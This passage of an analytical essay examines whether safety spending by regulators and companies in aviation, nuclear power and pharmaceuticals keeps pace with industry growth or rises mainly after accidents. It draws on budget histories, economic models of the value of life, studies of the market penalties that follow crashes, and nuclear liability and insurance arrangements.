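Fiscal year 2005 began the day after Merck withdrew Vioxx, and the surveillance office's funding fell by 9 percent that year. Funding rose by 37 percent over the next two years, to well above its 2004 level, then doubled in 2008, the first year under the new law. The doubling was therefore a reaction, but it came more than three years after the withdrawal. Fees supplied about two-thirds of the additional money in 2008, so the restriction that Congress lifted in 2007 had probably held back the office's funding.

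Hiring was slower. The surveillance office grew from 114 people in fiscal year 2008 to 193 in 2009, and an internal review suggested that it might need more than twice that number by 2011. Private companies were competing for the same specialists. The new-drugs office also kept the final say over most action on drugs already on sale. GAO questioned 30 surveillance office employees, and 17 thought their colleagues in new drugs still had more influence. The group is too small to represent the whole office, but its answers suggest that money alone hadn't made the two offices equal.

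The Act authorised another $250 million a year in appropriations. An authorisation only permits Congress to vote the money later, so counting the sum as spending in 2007 would overstate the response to Vioxx.

### What drug companies spend

Companies spend far more than the FDA on finding out whether their drugs are safe, but this spending is hard to separate from the rest of their research costs. The best-known estimate of the cost of a new drug, from Tufts University in 2014, is about $2.6 billion for each drug approved. This includes the cost of drugs that failed and nearly $1.2 billion for the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during development. The estimate is based on confidential figures from ten companies, which outsiders can't check, and some later estimates are closer to $1 billion.

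None of these totals measures safety spending alone. A few stages of drug development are mainly about safety, such as animal testing and the first small doses given to volunteers, but the larger, later trials measure benefits and side effects in the same patients. If a trial needs 1,000 patients to show that a drug works and the company enrols 3,000 to look for side effects, the cost of the extra 2,000 is clearly safety spending. But the first 1,000 also provide evidence about safety, and any way of splitting their cost between safety and effectiveness is arbitrary.

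Between 1938 and 1962 companies had to prove only that drugs were safe, so much of the increase in trial costs after 1962 probably came from having to prove that they worked. Proving that a drug works also protects patients, because serious side effects may be acceptable in a drug that cures a fatal disease but not in one that does nothing. The rise in safety spending after thalidomide is therefore enormous if all trial costs are counted, but much smaller if only toxicity tests and extra patients are.

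Spending after approval is even less visible, because companies don't usually publish what they spend on monitoring. They must collect reports of side effects from their products and pass them to the FDA, so this work should grow as more people take a drug. They also pay for studies of drugs already on sale. Before 2007 many of these studies were voluntary promises, and government inspectors found in 2006 that the FDA couldn't readily tell whether companies were carrying them out. The 2007 Act made some of them legally required, which probably raised compliance costs.

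### More fees and fewer staff by 2026

Fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs, up from 41 percent in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) gives the following figures for recent years, in nominal dollars.

| Fiscal year | From Congress | From fees | Total | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $689m | $1,308m | $1,997m | 65% |
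| 2023 | $761m | $1,522m | $2,284m | 67% |
| 2025 | $724m | $1,704m | $2,429m | 70% |
| 2026 (enacted) | $685m | $1,813m | $2,498m | 73% |
| 2027 (request) | $632m | $1,905m | $2,537m | 75% |

The total rose by a quarter between 2021 and 2026, and fees supplied all of the increase. Congress voted slightly less for human drugs in 2026 than in 2021, even before adjusting for high inflation. No drug disaster caused the increase, so it is much closer to default growth than anything earlier in the FDA's history. The fees must also be spent on specific purposes, which the companies help to negotiate.

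In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees, although the agency's total budget rose that year from $6.88 billion to $7.03 billion. The department said the cuts would fall mainly on administration and would spare inspectors and the reviewers of drugs, devices and food. But reviewers and inspectors depend on support staff, so their work could still slow down.

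The administration's 2027 request would cut congressional funding for human drugs by another 8 percent, while fees would rise by 5 percent. The FDA's current prescription drug fees expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them.

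## Does safety spending grow without an accident or a law?

Regulators' budgets mostly fell behind during the American booms in air travel, reactors and drugs. But those budgets don't include what companies spend, and there are good economic reasons to expect companies to spend more without an accident or a law. Customers value their lives more as they get richer, a company whose product kills people can lose sales, and an accident at one company can hurt its competitors. These incentives probably work best against accidents that happen often enough for customers and insurers to notice which companies are careless. They are weakest for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it causes.

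### Richer people have more to lose

A second car usually adds less to a person's life than the first one did, while extra years of life let a person enjoy everything they already have. As people get richer, they should therefore be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, built this idea into a model of economic growth. In the simplest version, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills that generation. To a close approximation, research is worth the risk if

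g > V × π / (1 − π)

where V is the value of being alive for a period, divided by consumption in that period. Jones uses a standard formula for how much people enjoy consumption, which gives

V = ū × c^(γ − 1) + 1 / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant for the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If γ is above 1, V rises with consumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 2 and ū is 1, so that V is c − 1, and that research offers 2 percent more consumption but carries a 0.4 percent risk of disaster. At a consumption level of 5, V is 4 and the gain needed to justify the risk is about 1.6 percent, so the research is worthwhile. At a level of 10, V is 9 and the gain needed is 3.6 percent, so it is no longer worthwhile.

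That version gives people no way to make life safer except by stopping research. Jones's fuller model adds a second kind of research, which produces life-saving goods such as airbags, pollution scrubbers and new drugs. A 1 percent increase in these goods per person cuts the death rate by β percent. As society grows richer, each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, at a rate that depends on γ − 1. But there are also fewer deaths left to prevent, and their number falls at a rate that depends on β. In the long run, the share of workers and scientists devoted to saving lives rises only if

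γ > 1 + β

If γ is smaller than that, the share shrinks towards zero. The model therefore supports growth without an accident or a law only for some values of γ and β.

Jones estimates β by comparing two American trends between 1960 and 2007. Age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year after inflation, which gives 1.2 / 4.1 = 0.29. This is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the whole fall in death rates to health spending. On that estimate, γ has to exceed about 1.3. Many studies of saving and investment put γ above 1.5, but some put it below 1.

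Research spending has moved in the direction the model predicts if γ is large. Health accounted for about 7 percent of American research and development in 1960 and about 25 percent in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, including the United States, health's share rose from 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Hall and Jones argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that health spending as a whole rises faster than income for the same reason. But health spending includes knee replacements and cosmetic surgery, and it leaves out safer roads and aircraft. People also buy much of their health care for their own benefit, whereas a safer reactor protects everyone nearby, whether or not they paid for it.

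The model also describes what an ideal planner would choose. Jones notes that simple market versions would shift resources in the same direction, but he sets aside whether markets would spend the right amount. The difference between what markets spend and the right amount can be very large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. If advanced AI posed a risk of that size over two decades, it could be justified to spend 5 percent of national output a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending worked. But calculating what safety is worth doesn't give any particular company or government a reason to pay for it.

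### A planner might also wait

Some technologies make people richer and more likely to die in a catastrophe at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a planner who faces this problem. The planner can reduce the risk by giving up some consumption, either to pay for protection or by banning a dangerous process. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is then

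risk = k × A^a × x^b

where k, a and b are positive constants. The model requires b to be larger than a, so that society can always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

While society is relatively poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption is very valuable and the future that a catastrophe would destroy is worth less than it will be later. The risk therefore rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, a slight reduction in risk is worth more than the lost consumption, and the share of resources devoted to safety increases from then on. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough for civilisation to have some chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the share spent on safety still rises, but a catastrophe is eventually certain.

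In the main simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year and γ is 1.5. According to the long-run formulas, consumption then grows by only 0.8 percent a year, while the yearly risk falls by 0.4 percent a year. If the simulation starts in 1949, the risk begins to fall in about 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the turning point easy to see, so that date isn't a forecast.

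In this model, the best available policy is to spend nothing on safety for a long period, which is an extreme form of lag. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing. It disappears if the first small amount of safety spending is extremely effective, although the risk may still rise for a while. The model is therefore a weaker argument that safety spending grows by default than it first seems. It gives a reason to expect a rich society to spend heavily on safety eventually, but not to expect spending to keep pace from the start.

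Rivalry may matter more than income. One commenter in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that fear of falling behind competitors can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a country is. The history of nuclear power gives this some support, since the United States opened reactors to private companies in 1954 mostly because of the Cold War.

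### How fast does the value of a life rise with income?

Economists usually use wages to estimate the value people place on their lives, because a dangerous job has to pay more than a similar safe one to attract workers. Suppose workers require an extra $4 an hour to accept one more death per million hours worked. Over a million hours, they together receive an extra $4 million for that additional death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

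Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, estimated the value of a life by comparing the wages of men in more and less dangerous industries. They used five American censuses and official death rates by industry, and allowed for education, race, marital status and other differences. The estimated value rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. It rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in national output per head. An increase of more than 1 percent, or an income elasticity above 1, means that people want to spend a growing share of their income on survival as they get richer.

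Other researchers have found both higher and lower figures. The last column below shows what each estimate implies if income doubles.

| Evidence, as listed by Costa and Kahn | Income elasticity | Value of a life after income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| American wages, 1940–1980 (their own estimate) | 1.5–1.7 | 2.8–3.2 times as high |
| Taiwanese wages, 1982–1997 | 1.5–2.5 | 2.8–5.7 times |
| Viscusi and Aldy, pooling many studies | 0.5–0.6 | 1.4–1.5 times |
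| Miller, pooling many studies | 0.9–1.0 | 1.9–2.0 times |
| Mrozek and Taylor, pooling many studies | 0.4–0.5 | 1.3–1.4 times |

The disagreement matters for Jones's model, in which the value of a life eventually rises γ percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. Costa and Kahn's estimates exceed the 1.3 required for the share of resources spent on saving lives to grow. The three pooled estimates in the table are all below 1.3, which implies that the share should shrink. Costa and Kahn suspect that differences in how researchers chose their samples explain some of the gap, but they don't know why studies of individual workers give higher figures.

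Their own estimate is imprecise because it uses only five census years. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.1 for one version and from 1.3 to 2.1 for the other. The main sample also leaves out transport and utility workers, whose recorded death rates swung widely from one decade to the next. Including them, along with older men, gives an elasticity of 1.8 but an even wider interval. The method also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. Airline passengers and people living near a reactor probably know less about their risks than miners do.

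Workplace deaths may be better evidence than the wage estimates that safety spending grows without an accident or a law. About 90 percent of the fall in the death rate between 1940 and 1980 came before 1960, when most regulation of workplace safety was still left to the states. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act wasn't passed until 1970. At least 82 percent of the fall came from industries becoming safer, rather than from workers moving to less dangerous ones. Costa and Kahn list newer machinery, pressure from unions and the higher wages that dangerous employers had to pay among the likely causes. But they also list state laws that raised compensation payments, so the fall didn't happen entirely without legislation.

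Aviation in the 1960s fits the income argument badly. If American incomes rose by 20 percent between 1962 and 1968, an elasticity of 1.6 implies that the value of a life would have risen by about a third. If the risk of flying a mile and the cost of reducing it had stayed the same, passengers should have been willing to pay about a third more per mile for safety. But FAA funding per passenger-mile fell by 57 percent, even before adjusting for inflation. Airlines and aircraft makers may have spent more of their own money, and flying did become safer, but rising incomes evidently didn't increase public funding at the same rate.

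### What a crash costs the company

Customers can also reward safety by avoiding companies that have accidents. Airlines are a good test of this because crashes are public and passengers often have a choice of carrier. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared how many passengers an airline carried after a crash with an estimate of how many it would normally have carried. They found little or no loss of demand before Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards.

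They also found that the airline's share value fell by an average of $4.5 million. That is roughly the value of a single life in 1980 by Costa and Kahn's estimates, so it is very small compared with the harm from an airliner crash. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, compare the share loss with a temporary loss of demand worth about $40 million for an average-sized airline, or 15 percent of a month's revenue. Lost revenue is larger than lost profit because an airline with fewer passengers has lower costs. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of the accident.

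*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that weren't. Share prices fell significantly only when the airline was to blame, which suggests that investors were reacting to more than the bad news itself. The paper attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. An average across all crashes may therefore understate the penalty for carelessness.

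Aircraft makers seem to lose more than airlines do after a crash. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer's shares lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He tried to isolate the market's effect and concluded that regulation and lawsuits didn't explain the whole loss. A faulty design can put off every airline that might buy the model, whereas passengers may regard one airline's crash as bad luck.

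The main early study of drug recalls is Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, which also covered cars. It measured changes in share prices around recalls and found that shareholders lost much more than the direct costs, such as destroying or repairing the product. Competitors' shares fell too. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. In a later study of dangerous drugs, Dranove and Olsen (1994) gave more weight to the cost of the stricter regulation that investors expected to follow. If they are right, some of the apparent market penalty is an expected compliance cost that would disappear without a regulator.

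A penalty after a crash doesn't show that a company spent more on safety before it. To affect spending, the penalty has to be large enough after allowing for how unlikely the crash is. Suppose a safety measure costs an airline $1 million a year and reduces its yearly chance of a fatal crash from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a crash costs shareholders $4.5 million, the expected saving is

0.01 × $4.5 million = $45,000 a year

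If the crash would kill 100 people and each life is worth $4 million, the expected benefit to passengers is

0.01 × $400 million = $4 million a year

The measure is worth four times its cost, but the airline would lose money by paying for it. Even a much larger penalty might have little effect if managers underestimate the risk or expect to leave the company before anything goes wrong. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to investors treating the shares as short-term investments. In their view, these losses give airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

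A small fall in an airline's share price after a crash doesn't prove that the incentive to spend on safety is weak, either. If passengers already believe that the airline is careful, one crash may not change their minds, and the airline may have spent heavily to earn that trust, which the share price wouldn't show.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. One plausible explanation is that airlines cut maintenance or training when money is short. If so, they must normally spend more on safety than the rules require. But this voluntary spending would follow profits more closely than traffic, and it could fall during a boom if competition lowered fares.

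### Utilities that depend on one another's safety

An accident at one company can cost others money. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences to all utilities, not just the owner of the damaged reactor. Even a well-run utility therefore had a financial reason to care about safety at the worst-run plant in the country.

The utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to this shared risk, describes how it works. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to each plant to watch people work and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. It reports the results privately to the utility's chief executive. Executives also learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor result embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they care about.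 An inspector from another plant may notice bad habits that a government inspector, checking against written rules, would miss.

No law required the utilities to set up INPO, so its budget is voluntary spending. But they set it up in reaction to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so it doesn't show that safety spending grows by default. By then the industry had sold most of its reactors, and its companies had shared the same risk throughout the boom without creating such a body.

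INPO also relied on the regulator's power. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's leaders left. Peer pressure probably works better when executives know the regulator can close the plant.

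Utilities could usually recover their costs from customers through regulated prices, which made it easier to agree to extra safety work. That protection ended for about half of the country's reactors when states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold the reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the plants that were sold with changes at those that weren't, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns and fires. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also produced more electricity.

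The likely reason is that a competitive owner loses revenue whenever its reactor is shut down, so maintenance that prevents shutdowns pays for itself. This is good evidence that profit and safety can go together when the same fault threatens both. It is much weaker evidence about meltdowns, which are too rare for the study to compare. The NRC and INPO also continued to inspect every plant, so the study doesn't show how either kind of owner would behave without supervision.

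### When the damage is larger than the company

Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and runs a plant that could cause $10 billion of damage. The yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, and a safety measure would halve it. The measure is worth

0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million a year

to everyone the accident might harm. But the company can lose only what it owns, so to its shareholders the same measure is worth

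0.0005 × $1 billion = $500,000 a year

A company that looks only at profit would refuse to pay $2 million a year for this safety measure, although the benefit is two and a half times the cost. If the possible damage grows to $20 billion, the measure becomes twice as valuable to the public, but its value to shareholders stays the same. As an industry grows, the danger can therefore increase without giving companies more reason to spend on safety. This happened with American reactors as they grew larger in the 1960s.

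By then Congress had limited what reactor owners could lose. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of liability cover per reactor, which Walker and Wellock describe as far more than any other American industry could get. The $60 million was close to the $66 million that General Electric charged for the whole Oyster Creek plant. The industry still considered this cover too little. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said that his company would build its Indian Point plant, near New York City, but wouldn't load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that without government cover his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

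The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of private cover and capped liability for an accident at the total of $560 million. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a limit to avoid giving the industry a "blank check", and he chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. Congress could vote more money after an accident.

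For an accident that caused $2 billion of damage, the cover would have worked out as follows.

| Who would pay | Amount | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | 3% |
| Federal government | $500 million | 25% |
| Victims, unless Congress voted more | $1,440 million | 72% |

The Act gave owners less financial reason to invest in safety, but its full effect is harder to judge. Without it, a utility might have gone bankrupt after an accident and paid victims less than $560 million. And if the manufacturers meant what they said, fewer companies would have built reactors. Their reluctance is evidence that liability influences companies before an accident, but the prospect of unlimited losses led them to ask Congress for protection, not just to spend more on safety.

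Anderson also used the bill to strengthen oversight. He was angry that the AEC had refused to publish its outside experts' report on the Lake Erie reactor and had then allowed construction despite their doubts. The Act therefore gave the expert panel a legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance. The cap may have reduced the owners' incentive to spend on safety, but the Act also made it harder for the regulator to ignore a warning.

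The cap applied only to claims from other people, so reactor owners still bore the loss of the plant itself. A meltdown that harmed nobody outside could still destroy a reactor and years of revenue, as happened at Three Mile Island. The risk of that loss gives a utility good reason to prevent core damage. It gives less reason to pay for measures that help only after a meltdown, such as a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan, because by then the utility has already lost the plant.

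### Can insurers do the regulator's job?

An insurer that pays for accidents has its own reason to prevent them, which may offset any carelessness that insurance encourages in the companies it covers. It can inspect a company, refuse cover until the company fixes a fault, and charge riskier customers more. An airline that cut its maintenance budget might pay more in total once its premium went up. Mitchell and Maloney found that premiums rose after crashes, which shows that this pressure exists, although the increase comes too late to prevent the crash that caused it. An inspection beforehand could prevent both the crash and the higher premium.

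Insurers can reward careful companies only if they can tell which ones are careful. Airlines make millions of flights, and minor incidents give some warning of larger ones. In 1957 insurers had almost no experience of commercial reactors, and nobody could say with confidence how likely a severe accident was. Insurers could still require good equipment and trained operators, but they couldn't accurately price the risk of a meltdown. Any new technology with rare but severe accidents, including AI, poses a similar problem.

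An insurer's financial interest in safety also stops at the limit of its cover. Under Price-Anderson, private insurers would have lost $60 million whether an accident caused $100 million of damage or $2 billion. They had a strong reason to prevent accidents but little reason to pay for measures that would only keep a large accident from getting worse. Congress partly addressed this in 1975, when it made all reactor owners share the cost of any accident that exceeded the private cover. This gave each utility a financial stake in how well the others ran their plants, four years before INPO existed. But the legal duty apparently wasn't enough to make them start inspecting one another before Three Mile Island.

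## Did accidents cause the increases, and did the increases last?

Market pressure didn't keep safety spending in line with growth. Many of the steepest increases came within a few years of a crash, a reactor accident or a drug scandal, but officials had often drafted a bill, begun a study or asked for the money beforehand. The accidents seem mainly to have affected when spending rose and by how much, and less often what it paid for. Most regulators' budgets levelled off within two to seven years, while most of the new rules stayed in place.

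### The record side by side

The table covers the major accidents with usable yearly figures, all in nominal dollars. It leaves out the 1937 sulfanilamide deaths and thalidomide because the FDA budget figures for those years come from officials' memories and cover only scattered dates.

| Event | Spending measured | Trend before | Change over the next three years | When it flattened or fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
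| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Aviation agency's appropriation | +70% in two years | +179% | After about six years |
| San Diego collision, September 1978 | FAA appropriation | No figure | +18% in the first two years | Growth slowed to 4% in the second year |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC, whole agency | +10% in one year | +43% | After about two years |
| Three Mile Island | NRC research | About +180% in four years | +40% | After about three years |
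| Three Mile Island | NRC inspection | No figure | +73% | After about seven years |
| Vioxx withdrawal, September 2004 | FDA surveillance office | Staff +73% in eight years | +25%, then doubled in the fourth year | Still rising in 2009 |

Much of the growth in NRC spending after Three Mile Island was inflation. The National Academies give one research budget in both current and 1985 dollars, which implies that prices rose by about 26 percent between 1979 and 1982. After adjusting for that, the NRC's total budget grew by about 13 percent, its research spending by 11 percent and its inspection spending by 37 percent. Spending on research contracts had roughly doubled after inflation in the four years before the accident, so research spending grew more slowly afterwards.

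### What would have happened anyway?

If spending was already rising before an accident, the accident can't account for all of the later increase. Extending the earlier trend gives a crude estimate of how much would have happened anyway. The aviation agency's appropriation grew by about 30 percent a year between fiscal years 1954 and 1956. At that rate it would have reached $438 million by 1959, compared with the actual $550 million, so the trend would account for 68 percent of the increase after the Grand Canyon collision. But the totals may include airport grants. Removing them cuts the earlier growth to about 16 percent a year, and the trend then accounts for only 25 percent of the increase. Two years is also a short period for a trend, especially when it starts just after deep cuts.

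The NRC's records allow a better estimate for 1980, when the supplement for work arising from Three Mile Island made up 54 percent of the planned increase. This split is uncertain, because seven months before the accident the commissioners were already discussing a request $27 million larger than the plan without the supplement. If the supplement paid for anything they had already wanted, the accident led to the funding for it but didn't create the need.

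People also tend to study the accidents that led to more spending, which makes such increases seem more common than they are. In a made-up example, 20 serious accidents happen and five lead to more spending. A book about only those five would show an increase after every accident, although the true rate is one in four.

*Policy Shock* compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its cases show that crises can lead to many different kinds of regulation in different countries, but not how often an accident leads to more spending. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which regulation typically did change, because they wanted to learn how it changes, not whether it does. As possible exceptions, they name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which may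 have produced no significant change in regulation, and the American acid rain programme of 1990, which did not follow a crisis.

### Focusing events and waiting proposals

Political scientists call a disaster that pushes a problem up the political agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). In his theory, officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections and public opinion change what politicians will support, all more or less separately. A proposal can therefore exist for years without being adopted. A disaster may then open a "window", a short period when the proposal's supporters can present it as a solution to a problem that everyone is worried about.

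Kingdon's idea covered powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences as well as disasters. The political scientist Thomas Birkland considers this too broad. His own definition requires an event to meet several conditions:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible.
- The harm falls on a particular place or group.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

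Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get. The groups involved also affect the outcome. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that after a disaster they often try to expand the issue or contain it.

The Grand Canyon collision met all of these conditions, since it killed 128 people in one place on one day. The harm from Vioxx met few of them, because its victims lived all over the country and had heart attacks at different times, and each heart attack looked like any other. DeLeo and colleagues note that slow harms usually reach the agenda through accumulating statistics, which may partly explain why the large increase after Vioxx took more than three years.

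### A drug bill four years older than the deaths

According to the usual account, which Wax gives in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), Congress passed the 1938 drug law in reaction to the sulfanilamide deaths. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin used this law to examine the general claim that tragedies lead to regulation. They thought the claim was so widely accepted that hardly anyone had tested it. They pointed out that we can't tell how a tragedy brought about a law just from the fact that the law came afterward.

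Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the bill in June 1933, more than four years before the deaths. The law professor David Cavers recalled in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt Congress would pass some law. The argument was over how strong it would be. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937. In 1936 the House killed the bill by 190 votes to 70, in a dispute over which agency would police advertising. Few members of the public knew about this. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, and only to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

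The deaths sped up the existing bill and also changed its content. Cavers had helped draft the original, and the drafters were asked to improve a system in which the FDA acted after a company broke the law. He thought Congress wouldn't have accepted a licensing system. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to stop companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it safe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and Congress put a similar requirement into the main bill. Cavers considered the deaths "directly responsible" for this addition. He also thought it quite possible that they would have happened even if one of the earlier versions had been law.

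Testing drugs before sale was probably the Act's most expensive requirement for drug companies. The accident therefore seems to have caused the most important increase in compliance costs, although the rest of the Act was already in progress before the accident.

Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power*, gives a somewhat different account, in which the FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. Officials may have wanted this power but left it out of a bill they hoped to pass. Cavers is probably the better guide to what the bill contained, though he admitted he was a biased judge of its success.

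Carpenter also doubts that the deaths alone moved Congress. Newspaper coverage was limited because most of the victims were African American men, whom the press largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after a government report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. By this account, officials and their allies in Congress had to turn the deaths into a focusing event.

### The hearings before thalidomide and the study before the Grand Canyon

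Senator Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and the FDA had helped draft a reform bill, but the bill was failing in Congress. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. According to Carpenter, Kefauver's subcommittee leaked the story to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments in October.

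The most expensive requirement of the 1962 amendments, that companies prove their drugs worked, also didn't match the accident very well. Thalidomide's victims suffered because the drug was unsafe, and the FDA had already been able to keep it off the market under the 1938 Act. The mismatch makes sense if Kefauver and his allies used the scandal to pass a reform they already wanted.

Aviation reform had begun before the Grand Canyon collision, and much less publicly. In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, complained that nobody had really examined the country's future air transport problems. His committee hired William Harding, an investment banker, to look into them. Harding's group reported in December 1955 and recommended the larger study that Edward Curtis began two months later.

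The collision happened while Curtis was working, and he sent in an interim report in April 1957 so that Congress could act on it that year. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the Cabinet approved his proposal for a board to develop a new traffic control system two days after receiving it, and Eisenhower signed it into law in August, almost word for word as Curtis had drafted it.

Curtis's final report recommended both an independent aviation agency and higher charges on the people who used the airways, so what happened to each proposal is a rough test of how much the collisions mattered. Congress created the agency 15 months later, after two more collisions, but didn't raise the taxes for 13 years. Having a proposal ready helped only if the accident seemed to call for it. The collisions were an obvious argument for putting one agency in charge of all aircraft but a much weaker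 one for taxing fuel, and taxes are harder to pass in any case.

Studies of financial regulation disagree about how often crises lead legislators to pass proposals that already exist. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that legislators in a crisis feel they must act quickly, so they adopt ready-made solutions, such as the ban after the 2008 crash on banks trading for their own profit. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven American laws passed between 1913 and 2020 and finds no general pattern of responding to crises. Proposals often changed substantially in Congress, as the drug bill did between 1933 and 1938.

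### Accidents that brought little new money

Some serious accidents barely changed the regulator's budget. After the crash that killed Knute Rockne in 1931, aviation spending rose only a little before falling in the Depression. Spending also rose after the San Diego collision of 1978, but President Carter had approved that increase before the collision.

The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant led to new fire rules, but most of the growth in NRC research was for emergency cooling. Before the Three Mile Island accident, other plants had similar malfunctions. These were warning shots, meaning incidents serious enough to reveal a danger but not so large that they prevent a response. They led to almost no spending because nobody had put the reports together.

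After thalidomide, Congress told the FDA to re-examine nearly 3,500 older drugs but gave it no money to do so. The Vioxx withdrawal had little effect on the FDA's budget requests at first. At an Institute of Medicine workshop in 2007, the former health secretary Tommy Thompson said the administration's budget request for 2008 included $11 million more for drug safety. An estimate from the late 1990s had put the cost of strengthening the FDA's monitoring of marketed drugs at more than $100 million, including one-off purchases. Thompson thought the proposed increases would barely keep the agency operating at the previous year's level.

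The number of deaths doesn't explain which accidents led to more funding. More people died at San Diego than over the Grand Canyon, and studies have traced no cancer deaths to Three Mile Island. It probably mattered whether the government had a plan that it could fund. Curtis was already working on one in 1956, while the FAA didn't publish its next long-term modernisation plan until 1982, after the controllers' strike. The FAA's appropriation then rose by 70 percent in three years, though no major crash caused the increase.

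Repeated accidents also seem to matter. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to create an opportunity for reform, and that experience with a problem usually has to accumulate first. The 1958 aviation reform fits this pattern, since it followed three collisions in less than two years. Budget pressure may also have limited spending, both in the Depression and in the late 1970s, when President Carter wanted a smaller federal workforce.

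The regulator's budget may also stay flat because the government makes companies pay instead. After the San Diego crash, the FAA announced new rules to prevent mid-air collisions, and after thalidomide, companies had to run larger trials. An accident can therefore raise safety spending even when the regulator's budget barely grows. Most of the new spending may be by companies, where it is much harder to measure.

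### Why rules outlast budgets

In the United States, a safety rule normally stays in force until someone changes it. To repeal one, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments, give reasons and be ready to defend its decision in court. Most regulators' funding, however, runs out unless Congress votes to renew it.

Companies may also stop fighting a rule once they have paid to comply. An airline that has installed collision-avoidance equipment would save only the maintenance cost if the rule were repealed, and it may want new competitors to have to buy the equipment too. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* is more critical of this tendency, arguing that institutional changes made in haste often last for many years. Rules can survive this way whether they prevent accidents or only waste money.

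This affects how long a response seems to last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accident adds $100 million a year to companies' costs and $50 million a year to the regulator's budget. The companies' costs stay the same, while the extra budget shrinks by a fifth each year. After five years the regulator has

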